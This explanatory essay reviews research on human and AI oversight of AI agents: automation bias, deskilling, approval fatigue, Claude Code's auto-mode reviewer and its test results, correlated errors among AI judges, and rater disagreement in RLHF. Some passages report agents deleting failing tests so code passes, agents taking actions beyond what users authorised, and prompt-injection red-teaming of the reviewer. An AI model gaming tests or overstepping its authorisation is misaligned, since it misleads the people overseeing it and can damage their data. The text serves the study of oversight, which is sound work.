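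AI help can cause mistakes, but it also prevents them. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, physicians classified deposits in the neck arteries from written scan reports. With help from an AI model, junior physicians made their most common mistake 21 times instead of 88. The AI also turned 33 of their 800 readings from right to wrong, mostly in borderline cases. The harm from this automation bias was much smaller than the benefit of the AI's help.

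### Do people lose the skill they need?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, the person who used to do it gets less practice and knows less about what is going on. But they still have to step in when the machine fails, which is often the hardest part of the job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this irony applies to AI agents. A developer who has let an agent write all the code for a year may be officially responsible for catching its mistakes, while finding them harder to recognise each month.

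The most discussed evidence for such a loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

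Before doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study wasn't randomised, and the patients in the two periods differed. The later group was slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and included more men, which makes them more likely. Adjusted for age and sex, the odds of detecting an adenoma were still about 31% lower in the later group. But the study didn't compare these centres with any that hadn't introduced AI, so something else that changed between autumn and winter could explain the drop. Doctors found almost exactly the same number of advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer, per colonoscopy in both periods.

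A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped, a difference well within chance. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for the mix of patients, that final rate was not significantly different from their starting rate.

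The two results may both be right. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' work without AI, the doctors were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline disappears after the AI is gone. According to Scientific American, the Polish team explains the decline by saying that constant exposure to AI can leave clinicians less motivated and focused, which sounds more like a change of habit than a lost ability. However, the Norwegian trial included only six experienced doctors, and they found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

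Even a temporary decline would be a problem for oversight. A developer who is used to an agent's warnings may pay less attention on the day the warnings stop working. But both studies measured how well doctors did the original job without AI, not how well people can check an AI, so they support only the half of Bainbridge's argument about practice.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and Ghosh, of the AI company Hugging Face, and Passi, of the research institute Data & Society, give their own version of the irony: "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that an agent's user has to pursue their own goal while following the agent's plan, judging its tools and foreseeing the effects of each command. The agent also works faster than anyone can read, and its repeated requests for approval lead to the fading attention that Brandwine describes.

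Users then look for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. But code could also pass because the agent deleted a failing test. As users do less of the work, they understand less of what they approve, which gives them more reason to rely on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals can become training data from which the next model learns the wrong behavior.

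This position paper reports no new experiment, and its evidence does not fully support its slogan. Much of the research it cites concerns people who use AI to write, learn or diagnose, rather than people whose job is to oversee it. The paper cites the Polish colonoscopy study but not the Norwegian trial, which found no lasting decline. Its case that fatigue leads to poor approvals is more convincing than its case that overseeing AI causes a permanent loss of skill.

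Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as it works. This difference does make an agent harder to supervise, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to supervise one, especially if companies give them fewer and better approval requests.

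Unlike Brandwine, they conclude that developers and employers should design agents and jobs around the limits of human attention. If they are right, some of the poor performance that critics blame on people comes from how companies make them work.

### What would have happened without the person?

An experiment can show that people miss many mistakes without showing that the AI would do better unchecked. In the false fire alarm test, for example, virtually every pilot shut down a working engine. The pilots were useless as a check, but a computer able to act on its own warning would have shut the engine down too.

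The heart-sound trial gives a better idea of how useful a weak check is. In the first block, the physicians reduced the AI's accuracy from 90% to 81%. In the last block, they raised it from zero to 58%. If an AI were always in one of those two conditions and all mistakes were equally serious, keeping the physicians would raise overall accuracy only when the AI was broken more than about an eighth of the time. If it broke down one day in a hundred, the hospital would get more correct answers by leaving the physicians out, as long as it could notice the breakdown some other way and stop using the AI.

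But mistakes are rarely equally serious. A missed heart murmur can be far worse than an unnecessary referral, and deleting the only copy of a payroll is far worse than a pause while a developer checks a folder. These experiments mostly give missed problems and false alarms equal weight. A person who makes the average score slightly worse could still be worth having if they prevent a few disasters, though none of these experiments shows that people are especially good at catching them.

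Failures were also much more common in these studies than they would be in most real work. The aid in Skitka's study failed on 12 events in 100, and the radiologists in Dratsch's saw wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases. Where failures are rarer, people could well catch a smaller share of them. Unlike the participants, though, a developer can open the folder, ask a colleague or make a backup, none of which requires better judgement than the agent's.

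In each of these experiments, the researchers knew the correct answer in advance, such as whether a gauge was in its red zone or a heart sound was abnormal. The experiments tested whether people catch factual errors when they approve or follow one recommendation at a time. None tested whether people would notice an agent that carried out its instructions perfectly but did something nobody wanted.

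## Does an AI reviewer catch more than a human one?

An AI reviewer can catch far more plainly dangerous commands than a person clicking through approval prompts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this with 1,053 people, who stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The AI reviewer stopped 89%. The AI's advantage is much less certain when an action is wrong only because the user didn't want it. In independent tests, AI reviewers approved most such actions.

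The pilots and physicians in the earlier experiments were the only check on their machines. A company that drops its approval prompts usually replaces them with a second model. The company therefore needs to know how that model compares with a human reviewer, and whether the human would catch anything the model misses.

### How Claude Code stopped asking

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. In the new "auto mode", an AI reviewer answers these requests instead of the user.

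Harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. For riskier ones, including most commands, a separate model looks at what the user has asked for and what the agent is about to do, then approves or blocks the action. When blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

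Auto mode was optional at first. In August, Anthropic made it the default on several plans and published its evidence in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

This removes only the human approval of most individual actions. The user still sets the task, can stop the agent and can review the finished code.

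Many users had already switched off every approval prompt, and for them an AI reviewer adds a check where there was none. A quarter of interactive sessions began this way, and 62% of users had at some point either switched off every prompt or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of 290 incident reports, and in 80 of those 105 the user had allowed every action without a prompt.

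### What the testers missed

Anthropic hired its 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run in either case.

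The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands. Anthropic gave the same commands to its AI reviewer, which blocked 937.

People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI's catch rate stayed flat. This matches the decline that Brandwine described at Amazon. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

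Fatigue within a session can't be the main explanation, because people missed about 83% of the commands even near the beginning. They may have brought a habit of approving from other work, or they may have found the commands hard to judge. Approval prompts usually show a command but not what it will do to the user's files, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 incident reports in which the prompt gave too little information for a real decision.

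Before a large task, Claude Code can present a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of these plans. They reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people read the plans but click through approval prompts for single actions.

That is plausible, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. A user can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, whereas most single actions are safe to approve. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a perfectly attentive user would reject far fewer than 3%. The planted commands are better evidence of inattention, because nobody had a good reason to approve them.

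### Did people catch anything the AI missed?

A company could keep both checks and let either one stop a command. The value of the person would then depend on which commands they caught, as well as how many. Anthropic reports that the AI stopped 800 commands that people approved, and that people stopped only 6 that the AI approved. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | AI stopped it | AI missed it | Total |
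|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person missed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the two would have stopped 943 commands. Adding the person therefore raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

We could not have learned this from the individual catch rates alone. The testers stopped 143 commands, more than the 116 that the AI missed, so the two checks together could have stopped everything, or the testers could have added nothing because the AI also stopped every command they caught. In fact, nearly all of the testers' catches were commands that the AI also stopped, so they added very little.

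People caught about 5% of the commands that the AI missed, compared with 15% of those it stopped. If their misses had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6. Their errors were correlated with the AI's, meaning that both missed the same commands more often than chance would produce.

The person added so little mainly because they missed 86% of the dangerous commands; the overlap mattered less. Sixteen extra catches would have raised the combined rate only to 90.5%. A reviewer who catches so few commands can't add much unless the other reviewer happens to miss those same ones.

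### Was there less harm in real use?

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. "Serious" harm meant something like deleting rows from a live database, or worse. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

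Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real users with something to lose, but the users chose their own mode. Those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced, or may have kept it for safer tasks. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, the share of serious ones would fall even if their number didn't. The comparison supports the experiment's result but would be weak evidence on its own.

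### How fair was the comparison?

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if users leave the agent running for longer. Its business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes). In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent software developer Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. He also pointed out that the AI had missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

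Anthropic paid outside firms to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, helped find weaknesses, and the reviewer's miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack the agent with hostile instructions placed in material it would read. None of its 720 attempts worked against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% worked against those models without a reviewer, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

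The testers had no stake in the code. A developer working on their own project, who could lose a database or a job, might read more carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, gives some reason to doubt this. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm were no more careful than the others, and reported approving without close review more often for six of the seven types of action.

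The survey asked developers about their habits and did not measure how much they catch, and those who approve hundreds of commands may have good reasons to skim the routine ones. Still, its results are consistent with the flight simulator study in which telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference. Having something at stake may raise the 13.6%, but nobody has shown that it would bring it close to 89%.

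People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, and seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

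Their job was easier than the testers' in several ways. They had 18 decisions to make and no programming to do at the same time. The prompts described each action in ordinary language, including who would receive a message or how much something would cost. Unwanted actions were also common, whereas a tester in Anthropic's study saw a single dangerous command in a whole session. The 13.6% therefore measures how people perform with the prompts that coding agents show them, and a company could probably raise it by showing fewer, clearer prompts.

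Another group in Yan's study had an AI reviewer that could approve an action or refer it to the person. It referred all seven unwanted actions, along with three of the eleven that the task required. People then approved 46% of the unwanted ones. If the reviewer had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all seven unwanted ones, but the assistant could not have finished the task.

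Those approvals may not have been mistakes. Someone who says yes when offered a lounge pass has made it part of their request. In Anthropic's study, by contrast, the right answer was clear because nobody wanted the planted command to run. An AI reviewer's task is much harder when an action is harmful only if the user doesn't want it.

### What happens when the danger is less plain?

The AI reviewer looks worse in Anthropic's March post than in its August study. The post describes 52 real cases in which Claude Code tried to do more than its user had authorised. The reviewer approved 17% of these, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

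In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might have treated a request for something related as approval for a far more drastic step.

The 52 cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any harmful action that nobody noticed. They also can't show whether people or the AI would do better, because a person had already caught the problem in some of them.

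Anthropic also tested the AI reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees, and it wrongly stopped about 40 of them (0.4%). The reviewer works in two stages. The first is a quick check that flags actions readily, and the second looks more carefully at whatever was flagged. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it would have stopped about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary ones. Anthropic accepted more misses to avoid most of those interruptions.

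Anthropic concluded in March that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and said the change was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. In its August post, it still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems. So even the company with the strongest evidence for replacing the human approver recommends keeping one where mistakes would do the most harm.

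### What have independent researchers found?

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran the first independent test of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests that made the goal clear but left the limits vague, such as which of several files or jobs the agent should delete. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the researchers counted as authorised. Of the actions it assessed, the AI reviewer missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly stopped 31.9% of the rest. Ji and colleagues say these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose harder cases than users normally produce.

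In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested three companies' AI reviewers on the same requests (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The reviewer in Claude Code approved 54% of the unauthorised actions, the one in OpenAI's Codex 93%, and the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code 80%. None stopped unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones, so the test gave no good evidence that they could tell the two apart.

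The reason was mostly missing information. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from some experiments. Under the researchers' answer key, the agent could delete only that user's files, but the user hadn't mentioned this limit. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up, so a reviewer could only have guessed those rules.

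Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, and gave the reviewers the same actions again. The share of unauthorised actions they approved fell to between 8% and 26%. They also stopped fewer authorised actions. Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model had not achieved this. The results for Claude Code, set beside Anthropic's own, show how much depends on the type of case:

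| Test of Claude Code's reviewer | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed | Good actions wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly dangerous commands (Anthropic, August) | 11% | not reported |
| Real cases of overreach (Anthropic, March) | 17% | 0.4% |
| Vague requests (Ji and colleagues) | 70% | 32% |
| Vague requests (Yang and colleagues) | 54% | 37% |
| The same actions with limits stated (Yang and colleagues) | 8% | 2% |

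The 8% is two misses out of 24, so it could easily be higher in a larger test. The researchers also wrote the added sentences from the answer key, which made them complete and correct. Real users will forget some of their own rules. Neither team tested people on the same actions. A stranger would also have had to guess, but the person who made the request would at least have known whose files they meant, if the approval prompt showed who owned them.

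*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents caused harm in 682 programming tasks where the obvious approach could leak a password, delete data or cause similar damage. With no approval, 19.7% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% in auto mode, a drop of about a quarter. The share of tasks completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 44.0%.

Both the agent and the reviewer in this test ran on models from companies other than Anthropic, and the runs without approval used different software around the agent, so the results may not reflect what Claude Code's users get. Wu and colleagues' own reviewer did better, with harm in 6.7% of tasks. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and checks what changed before deciding whether to keep the result. Like the added sentences in Yang's test, this helps the reviewer by giving it more information.

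### Can a second AI replace the second opinion?

If one AI reviewer misses 11% of dangerous commands, a company could cheaply add more AI reviewers instead of using people, but this helps less if the reviewers tend to miss the same commands. If their mistakes were unrelated, two such reviewers would both miss only about 1.2% of dangerous commands, and three would all miss about one in 750.

AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, to people as well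 as models. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also had nine models judge other models' answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy.

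An AI reviewer that resembles the agent may approve mistakes it would have made itself. In Yang's test, Qwen Code used the same model as agent and reviewer. The same problem can arise when developers train a model on AI feedback instead of human feedback.

### Why nine judges can be worth two

Statisticians have a simple way to express how much a group of similar reviewers is worth. Suppose n reviewers' errors all have the same variance, v. The correlation between any two reviewers' errors is r, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together.

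If we add up the reviewers' errors, the variance of the total has two sources. Each reviewer contributes v, which makes n × v. Each reviewer's errors also tend to move with those of the n − 1 others, which adds n × (n − 1) × r × v. To get the variance of the average, we divide everything by n²:

variance of the average = (v / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For m reviewers with unrelated errors, the variance of the average would be just v / m. Setting the two equal tells us how many independent reviewers the group is worth:

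m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between reviewers' errors, r, is 0, nine reviewers count as nine independent ones. They count as only five if r is 0.1, and as one if r is 1, because the other eight just repeat the first. Averaging four people's judgements therefore halves the noise only if they judge independently.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven companies. In one test, the models had to pick the better of two answers to a question. The nine judges were worth about two independent votes. We can work backwards to the correlation this implies:

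2 = 9 / (1 + 8r), so 1 + 8r = 4.5, and r ≈ 0.44

Kohli measured the correlation directly and also got 0.44. In the main experiment, the models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

Adding more judges would hardly help. As n grows, the formula approaches 1 / r, so at a correlation of 0.391 even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. The first five judges already provided 90% of what all nine did.

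The nine judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the majority would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges' errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost never have been wrong. A company that has three AI reviewers approve a command should therefore be much less reassured by a unanimous vote than it would be if the reviewers' errors were independent.

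Two models from different companies were only slightly less alike in their errors than two from the same company, and the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike.

Judging sentences differs from reviewing commands, so the correlation between AI reviewers of coding agents could be higher or lower. A company could easily measure it by giving two reviewers the same set of known dangerous commands and counting how many both miss, as we did with the people and the AI in Anthropic's study.

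### Are people more independent?

Kohli's results suggest that people's errors are less alike than those of AI models. For each pair of sentences, 100 people gave a judgement, and Kohli estimated that a group of ten drawn from them would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of sentences. By the same formula, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 between people's errors, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models on the same sets.

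This comparison favours people somewhat, because Kohli counted the majority view of the 100 people as the right answer. It also shows that ten people are worth only about five fully independent ones. People share many habits of thought and find the same cases confusing.

These figures compare people with other people. A company that already has an AI reviewer needs to know how similar a person's errors are to the AI's. In Anthropic's study, the correlation between the two was only about 0.09. But when the AI catches 89% of cases and the person 13.6%, the correlation can't rise above about 0.14, even if the AI catches every command the person does. The low correlation therefore reflects the difference in their catch rates more than any difference in how they think.

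The testers at least made their decisions without seeing the AI reviewer's. If an approval prompt also showed that the AI had rated the command safe, automation bias would probably make people more likely to agree with it, as happened to the physicians in the heart-sound trial. A company that wants an independent second opinion should record the person's decision before showing them the AI's, and should not let the AI's answer overwrite it.

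People are most likely to disagree with the AI when they have information it lacks. The testers lacked this advantage because they were working on somebody else's project in an artificial environment. A developer who knows that the temporary folder contains the payroll can catch a mistake that no number of AI reviewers would catch from the command alone. Likewise, only the user could have supplied the unstated rules that Yang's 132 actions broke.

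The user can state the limits in the original request instead of at an approval prompt. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence with the limits to the original request and restarted the tasks, none of the three agents attempted an unauthorised action in 384 runs. Claude Code finished 94% of its tasks correctly, up from 25%. The AI reviewers had approved most of the mistakes that this sentence prevented.

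## Is disagreement between people error or information?

The coding agents in Yang's test stopped overstepping once the user had stated the limits, because one person's wishes settled what counted as a mistake. No single person can settle that for a chatbot with millions of users, so its developers ask many people to judge its answers, and those people often disagree. Some of the disagreement is error, which developers can safely remove, but the rest is information about facts or values, which they hide if they reduce the judgments to a single verdict.

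### Three reasons to disagree

Suppose a company asks three employees whether its agent should delete customers' old messages to save on storage. The first clicks "yes" without reading the question. The second says no because she knows a court has ordered the company to keep its records. The third doesn't know about the order but also says no, because he thinks the messages belong to the customers.

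If people disagree because some were careless, the company can average more people's answers. Averaging works badly when some people lack information, because one person who knows about the court order should outweigh a hundred who don't. The company should tell everyone about the order and ask again. Differences in values remain even when everyone has read the question carefully and knows the same facts. If the company then takes a vote, it is deciding whose wishes count, often without anyone noticing.

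A company could tell these kinds of disagreement apart by asking the same people again a few weeks later, and by giving them all the same facts. Most collections of ratings don't allow this. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of how people label hateful and offensive posts, had only three raters per post. It acknowledges that a 2–1 split could mean that the raters draw the line in different places, or that one of them misread the post.

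Whether disagreement is an error also depends on what the raters are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may simply apply the developer's own views to cases the developer has no time to judge, so a rater who departs from those views has made a mistake. They may instead provide evidence. If they are reporting on a fact, a split means that somebody is wrong, but a split is itself the finding when the developer wants to know what a community thinks. Or raters may have some authority of their own, like a small legislature, and then the developer needs a fair way to settle their disagreements. Coyne recommends separating these roles. For example, experts could judge whether a medical answer is accurate, while a representative sample of the public judges whether it is offensive.

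### How ratings train a model

Developers usually turn people's judgements into a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne describes four steps:

1. People compare or rank different answers to the same request.
2. If several people judged the same answers, the developer combines their judgements, for example by majority vote.
3. The developer uses the results to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a score.
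4. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that it produces answers with higher scores.

The raters see only a tiny share of the answers the chatbot will give. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that the reward model learns from comparatively little human feedback and then scores everything else in the raters' place.

Many reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which links the scores of two answers, a and b, to the share of people who prefer the first:

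share preferring A = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If 70% of people prefer A to B, training pushes the two scores about 0.85 apart, because ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85. The formula assumes that everybody shares the same underlying scores and that choices vary around them at random, so it treats the 30% who preferred B as noise.

### How often do raters agree?

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two large sets of ratings in which several people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers. When cases with only slight preferences are excluded, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in the first set and 24% in the second. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for the first set and 0.39 for the second. The original public release of the second set left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

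The researchers then read a sample of the disputed pairs to find out why people disagreed. The most common reason was length. Some people wanted more detail than others in 38% of disputes in one set and 44% in the other. In about a fifth of disputes, the request was unclear and the two answers interpreted it differently. Factual errors and other defects played a part in only 14% and 24% of disputes, respectively. These shares overlap because a dispute could have several causes.

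This suggests that most disagreement isn't carelessness, though the researchers inferred the reasons from the answers rather than asking the raters. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa of about 0.59). Many of these disputes are about taste. Nobody is much worse off if a chatbot recommends a necklace in 350 words instead of 50, so the developer could let users choose a length. Disputes about when a chatbot should refuse a request are harder to settle that way.

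The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested favoured one answer about as strongly when people were divided as when people agreed. In the first set, AI judges likewise picked a winner in 73% of the pairs people agreed on and 74% of those they disputed. When people disagreed about whether the chatbot should have refused a request, the judge preferred the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A developer who trains on such verdicts takes a side in the dispute, perhaps unknowingly.

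### When the majority picks the worse answer

Suppose 100 people compare two answers, A and B. For 70 of them A is slightly better, a benefit of +1 each. The other 30 are badly harmed by A, at −5 each. The average effect of choosing A is:

(70 × 1 + 30 × (−5)) / 100 = −0.8

On average, then, people would be better off with B. But a majority vote picks A, and a reward model trained on all 100 choices also scores A higher. If the harm were −500 instead of −5, the average would fall to −149.3, but the training data would not change, because each harmed person would still cast one vote for B. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that a comparison between two answers doesn't record how strong a preference is or the reason for it.

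It is debatable whether anyone can measure one person's harm on the same scale as another's benefit. But a developer who uses only preference comparisons still faces this problem, because counting every preference equally is also a way of weighing harms against benefits.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example. A company trains a chatbot that helps American students apply to college, and asks its users which answers they find helpful. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. This saves most students a few seconds, but some low-income students never find out how they could afford college.

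### What preference learning does with hidden differences

In this example, the student's income is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the data the reward model learns from. They proved that standard preference learning combines preferences that differ because of hidden context using a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. The reward model ranks answers in exactly this order if it has unlimited data and the developer picks the pairs to compare at random.

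With only two answers, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote. With more, the two can come apart. Suppose there are two further answers, C and D. The 70 people rank the four answers A, B, C, D, and the 30 rank them B, C, D, A:

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Preferred to D | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 30% | – | 100% | 100% | 77% |
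| C | 30% | 0% | – | 100% | 43% |
| D | 30% | 0% | 0% | – | 10% |

B now comes first, although 70% of people still prefer A to B. B gains from being everyone's first or second choice, but it wins only because C and D happened to be in the comparison, not because A does serious harm. If A instead harmed 10 people by 50 each, its average effect would be −4.1, yet it would win with 90% to B's 70%.

The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the 70 people pretended that B was the worst of the four, B's count would fall to 30% and A would win. Paid raters may have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users who rate a chatbot's answers might have more.

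Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that averaging is harmless if the hidden differences shift the value of every answer in the same random way. The reward model then ranks answers by their average benefit. Ordinary carelessness is roughly like this, since a distracted rater is about as likely to misjudge one answer as another. But when the differences depend on the answer, as they do when a particular group needs to hear about Pell Grants, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many people take part.

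### Can a model learn the spread instead?

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should learn a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one. One version estimates the average and variance of those scores. An answer nearly everyone finds acceptable can have the same average as one that people either love or hate, but a much smaller variance. The developer can look at the divisive answers, or tell the system to avoid any answer that might score very badly.

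One experiment tested this on ratings from people who had received different instructions. Some had to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and the training data didn't show which instruction applied. The resulting reward models were then tested on cases where a user had tried to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of these cases. A model that learned a range of scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the bottom of that range, did so in 13%. It was nearly as good at recognising helpful answers (66% compared with 68%). When the same model didn't rank answers by the bottom of the range, it scored the harmful answer higher in 32% of cases, so learning the range helped only when it was used cautiously.

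Zhang and colleagues tested similar reward models on real disagreements between people. Given one pair of answers that sharply divided people and another that didn't, their best models identified the divisive pair about 62% to 65% of the time. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than chance. This is progress, but such a model would still miss many disputes.

The method can detect a dispute but doesn't settle what to do about it. Judging every answer by its worst likely score protects the 30 people harmed by answer A, but it also lets any small group with extreme views block an answer that helps everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Because the method still learns from comparisons, it also can't reliably tell a mild objection from a serious one. To learn that, a developer would have to ask people how much an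 answer matters to them, and why.

### Can AI raters stand in for people?

Human ratings are expensive, so developers began to replace them with judgments from AI models, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The best-known early example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a set of principles, and a model uses them to judge answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field, RLAIF has matched human feedback on tasks such as summarising and dialogue at a much lower cost. People still write the principles, but they no longer judge each answer.

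AI raters can be about as reliable as people if the rules are clear. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and an AI judge decided whether chatbot responses broke specific rules. The AI agreed with a person 86.7% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time.

An AI rater can even seem to agree with people more than they agree with one another. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes an AI judge that rated when and how a chatbot should speak up in a group conversation. The judge matched an individual's vote 66% of the time, while people matched each other only 47% of the time. But an AI can get this kind of result without understanding the minority. If 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B, an AI that always says A will agree with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, even though it is wrong about everyone who prefers B. Two randomly chosen people will agree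 only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this in three sets of ratings of software, such as how readable a piece of code was. It compared the AI judges' ratings with the middle rating of a group of people, and each person's rating with the middle rating of the others. On this fairer test, the AI judges did worse than people overall. Three much newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better.

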